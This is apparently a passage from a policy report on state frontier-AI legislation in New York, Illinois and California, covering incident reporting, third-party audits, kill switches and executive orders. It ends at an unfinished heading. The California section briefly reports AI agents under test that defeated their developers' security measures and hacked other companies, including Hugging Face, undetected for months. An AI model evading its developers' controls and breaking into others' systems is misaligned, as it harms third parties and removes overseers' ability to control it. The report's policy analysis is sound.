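The sponsors still ended up with a stricter law than California's. Their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a $1 million maximum in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

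Some gains depend on a few words. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explains that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while SB 53 requires a description of how it approaches them. This could matter because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document. A company that wrote two vague paragraphs about biological weapons would have a harder time defending them in New York.

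The new office is probably the most important gain. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and it can write rules to implement the law. It may also consider requiring more reporting, such as what a company did after an incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no such general power, and that the New York department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar leading role on AI. The office could therefore fix some of the weaknesses in the incident rules without a new statute, but it could hardly restore the ban on releases that legislators had agreed to delete. How the office uses these powers will depend partly on the governor, who appoints the department's head.

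Large developers will each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement that names their contacts and main owners, and renew it every two years. Neither SB 53 nor the earlier versions of the RAISE Act had this requirement. The requirement is closer to registration than to a license, because the text doesn't let the office reject a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

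New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, as did the June text. MultiState thinks this limit could help the law survive a claim that New York is regulating commerce in other states.

Bores and Gounardes called the result a victory, and Gounardes described it to City & State as "the strongest law in the country". That was defensible in December 2025 if the law is compared with California's SB 53 rather than with the bill they had passed in June. But Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, thought it went no further in substance than SB 53.

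### Hochul's stated reasons

Hochul issued a memorandum with her signature. Berman and Oberfield quote her main objection, that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She wrote that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications", including standardized criteria for safety frameworks, 72-hour reports and the new office.

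The objection applies to part of the June text. Developers would have had to guess what a court would accept as "appropriate safeguards" or "unreasonable risk", because no settled standard yet defines these terms for AI models. But the June text was specific about incidents, test records and who had to comply. Vagueness does not explain why the maximum penalty fell by 90 percent, or why a company's revenue should matter more than its spending on training. If vagueness had been the only problem, the office she agreed to create could have defined the terms by regulation. "Clarifications" is also a poor description of repealing every section of the law and replacing it.

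One item in the memorandum did address a real problem. Hochul wrote that when an unrelated third party has modified a model, the developer may state the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. Developers of open models had reason to worry about the same problem under SB 1047. S 8828 has no clause on this, but nothing in it stops a developer from including such a statement.

Hochul publicly defended the law on grounds of uniformity, saying it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. She used the fear of a patchwork of state laws, which Lamont had used to stop a bill, to justify choosing California's text over New York's. Copying California reduces the cost of complying, since a developer can reuse most of its paperwork. It also makes the weaker of the two laws the standard, which is why the sponsors had wanted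 SB 53 to be a minimum. Neither DWT nor Berman and Oberfield quote Hochul predicting that New York would lose jobs under the June text.

### Lobbying on both sides

Opponents of the bill did make the economic argument. In the week Hochul sent her rewrite, the super PAC Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores, who was campaigning for Congress. The ads claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs", according to Axios. The group, funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had pledged $100 million to defeat candidates who favored regulation. A separate network backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI rules in New York that year, Lapowsky reported. The American Prospect (2025) wrote that technology interests that preferred the California text had held fundraisers for Hochul in the preceding weeks.

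Supporters also had money and prominent names. Bores had hosted a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, also advocated for the RAISE Act (Zeff, 2025, *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*).

One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Both sides raised money, so the fundraising cannot settle this. Her proposed text is better evidence of industry's influence, because AI companies had been asking for SB 53 and that is what she sent. But she does not seem to have simply passed on a lobbyist's draft. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53, and the governor's version left those parts out.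 In public, Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, supported aligning with California as a way to create "a national standard".

After the signing, Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the law as a step away from a patchwork of state laws. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support. Both already had to prepare for SB 53, so a similar New York law required little extra work, while the June text would have let courts decide which of their risks were unreasonable.

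### The November 2026 veto of accuracy warnings

A year later Hochul vetoed a much smaller AI bill. A 3411 would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear notice that the system's output "may be inaccurate". Its sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, wrote it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including them. The bill had 30 lines, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), and passed almost unanimously.

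The legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026, and Hochul again waited until November to call it up. It was in a batch of 61 bills, of which she signed 40 and vetoed 21, as Clark (2026) reported in *Full list*. She vetoed this one. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, quotes her as supporting "thoughtful, smart guardrails" but objecting that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". The bill would have covered artistic and expressive work that nobody expects to be factual, and might therefore have violated the First Amendment.

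The constitutional argument is stronger for some products than for others. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed states, within limits, to require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. A notice that a chatbot's answers may be wrong looks like such a disclosure. The same notice makes little sense on software that writes fiction or animates a film, and a court might well ask what deception it prevents. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association both lobbied Hochul on the bill.

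Her objection to the bill's breadth closely matched what business groups had told her. CCIA (2026) complained in August of unclear definitions. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* objected that the rule applied to every system, including those that could do no harm. The American Fintech Council's *NY AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* added that a warning repeated on everything does not help people judge when to be careful. This last point is good, although it applies equally to the warning ChatGPT already displays by choice.

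The veto shows that a governor can reject an AI bill without claiming that it will drive companies away. But it is weak evidence on whether economic reasons usually dominate, because a one-line notice costs almost nothing and no company could plausibly have threatened to leave the state over it. In both decisions Hochul objected to breadth, which is partly an objection to cost, since a broad rule reaches more businesses. She had asked for far larger changes to the RAISE Act, so she could have asked for a chapter amendment limiting the notice to chatbots that answer factual questions. Vanel, who thought he had already agreed on flexible wording with the industry, hopes to negotiate a new version with her in 2027.

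Hochul's data center policy is harder to reconcile with the idea that she puts investment first. Earlier in 2026 she imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers without waiting for the legislature, and made it central to her reelection campaign when polls showed that voters distrusted them. Unlike an accuracy notice, a moratorium directly stops construction and the jobs that come with it. Legislators have since passed a stricter moratorium, which technology companies strongly oppose, and she has until the end of December to sign or veto it.

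## Illinois: mandatory audits signed without a veto fight

Sponsors in California and New York gave up independent audit requirements before their states enacted frontier AI laws. Illinois enacted such a requirement in 2026 with hardly any resistance from its own politicians. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on 6 July. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an outsider to check that they follow their own safety plans.

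The bill moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill's sponsor, Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May, 16 days before the House vote. The Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, became co-sponsors. On the day of the House vote, Pritzker announced on social media that he would sign the bill, according to Varona's (2026) *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*.

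### What the law requires

Most of SB 315 comes from the California and New York laws, including the definition of a large frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that went to Pritzker, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. As in California, the company writes the framework itself and may change it later. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. Illinois chose California's looser wording over New York's, so the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" these subjects.

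Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As in New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

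The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. They may tell the state, federal authorities or their managers about a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. SB 315 amends the state's general Whistleblower Act too, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation in good faith is also protected. The clause exempting whistleblowers' reports from public records requests seems to cite the wrong section of the law, perhaps because the bill moved so fast.

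Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which apply to large developers and reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty would be at most 0.6 percent of such a company's annual revenue. "One could argue 3 million is not enough, but this is a beginning step," Attorney General Kwame Raoul said in CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*.

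The duties start in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection for all frontier developers; disclosure statements, fees and summaries of internal risks for large ones |
| 1 January 2028 | Safety frameworks and annual audits for large frontier developers |
| 1 January 2029 | The emergency management agency's first yearly report on incidents, with any recommended changes to the law |

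Only the law's framework and audit requirements start in 2028, although *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gives that date for the whole law. The delay matters little for the frameworks because California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026.

### How the audit works

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. A company that passes the revenue threshold after 2027 has 90 days before the duty begins. Each covered developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the law, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. The audit does not cover the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework must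 explain how the company responds to incidents.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But a company can replace a strict auditor with a more forgiving one the following year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors, so an accounting firm that had brought in a few such experts could probably qualify.

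The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but nobody has agreed on any for the safety of frontier models. In practice, the auditor will mostly test the company against its own framework.

The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

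The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, but the law gives them no express right to the full version. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with another law, and the developer must justify them. The attorney general might obtain the full version in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first reports until well after January 2028.

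### What an audit can and cannot find

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone with biological weapons before release, but the company skips those tests for one model to meet a launch date. An auditor who reads the internal records could discover this and would have to describe it in the report. The attorney general could then seek a penalty, because breaking the framework is a violation. California and New York would probably need a whistleblower to find out. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. Dougherty reports that New York requires a single audit when a company first qualifies as a large developer, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit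 in either state's law.

Suppose the company runs all the tests it promised, but its framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new pathogen without human help. A model that guides an amateur through making a known pathogen would pass, and the auditor could report full compliance. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit at the signing. A company can do everything in its framework, he told Dougherty, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." He wanted outsiders to judge the risks of the models themselves as a next step.

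The law does not require auditors to test a model, and they can't delay a release. A yearly audit may also come months after the public has started using a model. Companies also have an incentive to make few specific promises, because that makes them easier to audit, and the loose word "approaches" leaves room for vague ones. The requirement to publish the framework weakens this incentive, because competitors, journalists and legislators can see how little a company has promised.

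### Why the audit passed in Illinois

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also called for yearly audits, though they were not among his three main objections. Auditors would have checked compliance with a law that banned unreasonably risky releases and required reasonable care, so an unfavorable report could have helped the state argue that a company had acted unreasonably, with damages at stake. The Illinois audit is much less threatening because an unfavorable report shows that a company broke its own rules, for which the maximum penalty is fixed.

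OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will have to pay for audits, endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic had stopped short of fully endorsing it. Anthropic also requested some of the amendments to SB 315, as did the emergency management agency, Secure AI and Senate Republicans (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The two companies' endorsements made it hard to argue that the audit would be impossible for a leading developer or drive it away.

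The companies supported the bill in large part because of the shared template. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states had about 40 percent of the US market for AI. SB 315 also lets developers comply with federal rules instead, if the emergency management agency finds the federal rules on incidents, catastrophic risk and audits equivalent. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 probably wouldn't qualify, because the federal rules must require an audit.

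Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois has made the rules more uniform. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an addition to the patchwork of state laws. The audit is an extra cost, but it does not conflict with the other two states' laws, and a developer can give an Illinois auditor the framework it wrote for California. Illinois also reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, so its cities cannot add their own rules.

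The lack of a federal law gave Pritzker a reason to act, as it had Newsom and Hochul. At the signing he said Congress and the president were unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He also blamed a "mindless rush to riches" among technology leaders for a race to the bottom. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* calls Pritzker a potential presidential candidate, and defying President Trump's order against state AI laws is unlikely to hurt him with Democratic voters. The order does not seem to have deterred Republicans in Springfield either, since only five senators voted against the bill.

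Pritzker presented being first as an achievement, calling SB 315 a "bipartisan, first and most protective in the nation law" (Reed 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). In 2024, Lamont had cited the prospect of going first as a reason to oppose Connecticut's bill. But Illinois was the third state to adopt the main template and was first only in requiring audits, so Pritzker took a smaller step than Lamont would have by signing Connecticut's bill.

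These causes are hard to separate because they all favored signing. The companies' support probably mattered most. The trade groups would have accepted a copy of California's law, so the audit was the only large dispute left, and they had trouble claiming to speak for the industry once two of its leaders had endorsed it. Pritzker's politics may explain his enthusiasm, but even without them he would have had little reason to veto a bill that no House member had opposed. Both chambers also passed the bill with far more than the 36 Senate votes and 71 House votes needed to override a veto.

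The House sponsor, Democrat Daniel Didech, argued that the dangers were already real, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. These are poor examples of what SB 315 covers, because most shootings and attacks on utilities would fall below its minimum for a catastrophe. That minimum, the same as in California's law, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

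### The economic objections

The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, the state's counterpart to Connecticut's DECD, took no visible part in the debate. It may have advised Pritzker privately, but SB 315 gives it nothing to run. The bill also did not much affect its job of attracting employers, because the developers that dominated the debate have their headquarters elsewhere. Pritzker had far less frontier AI development to lose than Newsom, who had to consider companies that might leave California. The emergency management agency, which will administer the bill, was the state agency that shaped it.

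Business groups made the economic argument themselves. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) warned Edly-Allen on 22 May that SB 315 and similar bills would probably lower Illinois's place in the association's own ranking of states that support innovation. It asked her to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026), sent to Pritzker on 2 June, predicted that researchers, investors and frontier AI development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions". NetChoice did not estimate how much Illinois would lose. Its prediction has the same flaw as the warnings in other states, because the audit duty applies regardless of where a company is based.

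Jeremy Kudon, who heads American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none, but no firm with less than $500 million in revenue has to hire an auditor. He has a stronger point about companies that build on other people's models. The law counts the computing power used for fine-tuning together with that of the original training run, so a start-up that adapts a large open model might count as a frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, which is a modest burden. Kudon also thought $500 million would soon be a small sum in AI. If he is right, the audit will reach more companies over time unless legislators raise the threshold.

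Opponents' main objection was practical. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argued that no credible system of auditors, standards or certification yet existed, and that Illinois should study the question first, as Virginia had. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, feared that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This worry is fair when a company promises something like "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether it had provided them.

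Legislators partly addressed these objections. On 13 May Curran complained that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", and amendments over the following week added the rules on auditor competence, report contents and confidential material. They also delayed the deadline from 2027 to 2028. MultiState calculates in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The White House accord has since weakened the claim that audits are impossible, because its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any.

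NetChoice's testimony to a House committee on 26 May was less careful than its later letter. NetChoice (2026) attacked a ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk. Neither was in the bill the Senate had passed five days earlier.

In its June letter, NetChoice also proposed a compromise in which Pritzker would return the bill with a recommendation to strike the audit clause, leaving a law close to California's and New York's. He signed the bill unchanged. CCIA's proposed study would have left the audit requirement to a later vote, but under SB 315 audits begin in 2028 unless legislators change the law. Opponents can still ask for a change in the 2027 session, and Colorado's legislature has already delayed the start of its own AI law.

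## California: mandatory safety standards by executive order in 2026

When Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require outside checks or the ability to shut a model down. Newsom had rejected both requirements when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. On 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to work out how California could impose them. Two months later the state published recommendations that in several ways went further than SB 1047, and in early December he announced another order, to prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed.

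None of this placed a new duty on AI companies, because an executive order can reach them only through existing laws or the state's purchasing requirements.

### The March order on state purchasing

Newsom had already used the state's position as a customer in *Executive Order N-5-26*, signed on 30 March 2026, where he called public procurement "one of the most powerful tools" governments have to shape markets. He gave the departments of General Services and Technology 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The Government Operations Agency had the same deadline to recommend ways for the state to avoid contracting with companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

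Under such a certification, a company that wants to sell the state a chatbot that answers questions about disaster relief would have to explain how it checks the chatbot for bias. It could comply by honestly describing a weak policy, although the state might then prefer a competitor. A company that doesn't want state contracts could ignore the certifications. Newsom also limited the certifications to what existing procurement law allows, because he could not change that law by himself.

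Policy specialists who spoke to Axios doubted that the order had much legal force but expected it to influence companies because they all want California's business. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy called it "a pretty powerful signal to the market" in Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules*. Such influence is plausible because a vendor that writes a bias policy for California can easily reuse it elsewhere. OpenAI welcomed the order, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment.

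Purchasing rules also have a legal advantage, because the preemption bill that President Trump requested in December 2025 was to exempt them. Newsom used the order to distance California from federal purchasing decisions as well. If the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk and the state's security chief finds the label improper, California's departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from it. Axios interpreted this provision as a reference to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

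R Street's *California’s AI Contradiction* accused Newsom of imposing "stringent standards" without the analysis he had demanded when he vetoed SB 1047. The criticism was premature because the order set no standards for vendors. In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), the governor's office said only that the state would "explore" them.

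### What Newsom ordered in September

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency three instructions. Two of them speed up laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813, by Jerry McNerney, who also wrote the workplace bills, lets the state certify independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The agency must publish the application rules for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. By 1 December 2027 it must complete a task that the order identifies only by section number, apparently the auditor registry. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article,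 notes that neither law requires AI companies to hire verification organizations or auditors.

The remaining instruction concerned new legislation. By 16 November 2026, after consulting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts, the agency had to advise on whether it was feasible and useful to amend state law to:

- place a verification organization inside each large frontier developer to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
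- have developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- make companies report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Each item has a counterpart in Scott Wiener's SB 1047, though an evaluator working inside a company would see far more than that bill's annual auditor. Newsom did not ask about reviving the bill's duty of care or its provision for damages.

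Newsom issued the order under "the authority vested in me by the State Constitution and statutes", a general formula, and cited no law that would let an agency regulate developers directly. He could tell an agency to write a report or finish a job early without such a law, but he would have needed one to make OpenAI build a kill switch. California's Emergency Services Act lets a governor issue orders with the force of law during a proclaimed emergency, as Newsom did in the pandemic, but he proclaimed no emergency here. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the state, so nobody can use it to sue if the agency misses a deadline.

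Some descriptions made the order sound stronger than it was. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) mentioned a proposal to have third parties "write safety plans" for frontier companies, but the order concerns verifying plans that the companies write themselves. The headline of Kuang's (2026) *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* also overstates the order, which required the agencies to produce recommendations rather than rules. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) correctly noted that the order did not yet require a shutoff.

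### Why Newsom changed course

In the order, Newsom cited apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. He also cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

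The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires developers to report loss of control only when someone dies or is hurt, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to tell the state that its agents had broken into another company. This gap is Newsom's most specific reason for new legislation, and it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

The industry's position had changed as well. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and for third-party monitoring. Several other industry leaders endorsed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept such monitoring, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Because developers were now asking for some of the rules, a governor had less reason to fear that strict rules would drive them away.

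Newsom also had political reasons. He is a likely presidential candidate in 2028. President Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", which made it easy for Newsom to set himself apart. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to run any system he proposed and answer for its costs.

His defenders can say that he was following his 2024 plan, which was to get better evidence before accepting strict rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says that risks once considered hypothetical have become documented concerns. This is a good defense of the new incident rules, because few people in 2024 could have specified which events a company should report. It is a weaker defense of the delay on shutdowns, because the reason a developer should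 be able to turn off its own model was already clear before the 2026 incidents.

### The November recommendations

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the four outside advisers Newsom named on 23 September: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and technical systems for governing AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They had less than eight weeks for the work, and the state published the resulting 85-page report on 18 November.

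According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendation is that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Independent organizations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Unlike Illinois's auditors, they would check whether a company had met the state's minimum standards as well as its own promises.

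Companies would also need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Newsweek, the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown. A direct order would be faster, which matters if an agent is attacking other companies' systems. But a mistaken order could cut off every hospital and business that relies on the model, so the legislature would need to decide who can issue one, on what evidence, and how quickly a company can appeal.

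The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 had no such rule. "Without human input" will be hard to write into law, for the same reason as the human-involvement test in Virginia's vetoed bill. A developer whose engineers approve a model's designs without understanding them could claim that humans had taken part.

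Other changes are more routine. The deadline for reporting most safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and the deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours. A company that invests heavily in AI research would count as a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue, much as it would have under New York's RAISE Act before Hochul rewrote it.

### How officials now put the economic argument

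In his 2024 veto message, Newsom cited California's 32 leading AI companies to show how much a strict law might put at risk. He repeated the figure in the September 2026 order (the March order gave 33 of the top 50), but used it to argue that California's laws had proved that "innovation and economic growth are fully compatible with common sense regulations". Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, said when the recommendations came out, "We don't have to choose between safety and innovation."

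This is weak evidence for the new proposals. SB 53 had been in force less than nine months when Newsom wrote the order, and its requirements are too light for its record to show how developers would respond to a state that could halt their models.

The hacking incidents also gave supporters of regulation an economic argument, because the damage fell on companies that had no part in building the models. Neither 2026 order assigns any work to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development. Newsom gave the safety work to officials responsible for government operations and emergencies, whose jobs do not depend on recruiting employers.

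### Reactions to the recommendations

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collected responses to the report the day after its release. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praised the embedded evaluators, the mandatory minimum standards and the emergency powers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but found it useful. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or act under existing powers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, thought the report should be the "starting gun for action".

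Bullock also identified an important gap in the report, which leaves the legislature to decide who will choose and pay the verifiers. If California let developers do both, as Illinois does, even strict state standards might depend on verifiers who need to keep those developers as clients.

The governor's office published only favorable responses, and none came from an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted outside monitoring, but they may still oppose state-written standards or giving an official the power to order a shutdown. Serious opposition may well begin only when legislators publish a bill with definitions and penalties.

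The state was also trying to use existing law. In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards in place. Bonta needed no executive order to sue, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and winning it could take years.

### An order to prepare for laws that have not passed

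On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week, "amplifying" newly drafted AI safety bills. The order would let agencies start administrative work before the bills become law, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations but did not name them. McNerney has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, though he announced it in October, before the report came out.

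Agencies can consult experts, plan hiring and draft standards before a statute exists, which might save months later. They cannot adopt binding standards for AI developers until the legislature gives them the power, or shorten SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, because the legislature wrote it into the law. If legislators change the bills substantially, as they have with almost every AI bill of the past three years, some of the preparation will be wasted.

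The order could also affect the negotiations, since legislators may find it easier to vote for standards if a draft already exists. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would inherit agencies already working on Newsom's plan. When a reporter asked Newsom whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was leading his own and that there was "no time to waste."

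Newsom would prefer a special session. Under the state constitution, an ordinary bill passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, although CalMatters reported that a special session would allow the laws to take effect immediately. Only an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, takes effect at once. Either would take effect sooner than an ordinary bill passed in the regular 2027 session, which would normally do so in January 2028. The new legislature is sworn in on 7 December, so Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call the session.

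### What binds companies, and what Becerra could undo

| Measure | Whom it binds | What a new governor could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Ask for changes, but not repeal it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | State agencies, and the verifiers and auditors who take part | Drop Newsom's faster timetable, but not the laws |
| March purchasing order | State agencies, and potentially companies that want state contracts | Revoke it |
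| September safety order | State agencies | Revoke it |
| November recommendations | Nobody | Ignore them |
| December order (planned) | State agencies, once issued | Revoke it |

Becerra could weaken the September order without revoking it, because its two remaining deadlines, in May and December 2027, fall after Newsom leaves office, and Becerra will choose who runs the agency that has to meet them. SB 53 is much harder to abandon because it is a statute. Becerra would need majorities in both chambers to repeal it, and the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, can enforce it even if the governor objects.

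Becerra has promised to go further than current law. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he wanted to put standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement, saying only that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". He has not yet publicly committed to signing a bill that includes the cap.

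## What the evidence says about jobs, cost and firms leaving

Officials who opposed strict AI laws usually warned that they would cost jobs and investment. That warning combines four claims: companies will move to another state, start-ups will face costs they can't afford, differing state laws will multiply those costs, and a strict law will give the state a reputation for hostility to business. The claim about moving is the weakest, and the claim about start-ups is the best supported by research. Nobody has measured the effect of a broad law on high-risk AI, because Colorado replaced its 2024 law before companies had to comply.

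### Would companies leave?

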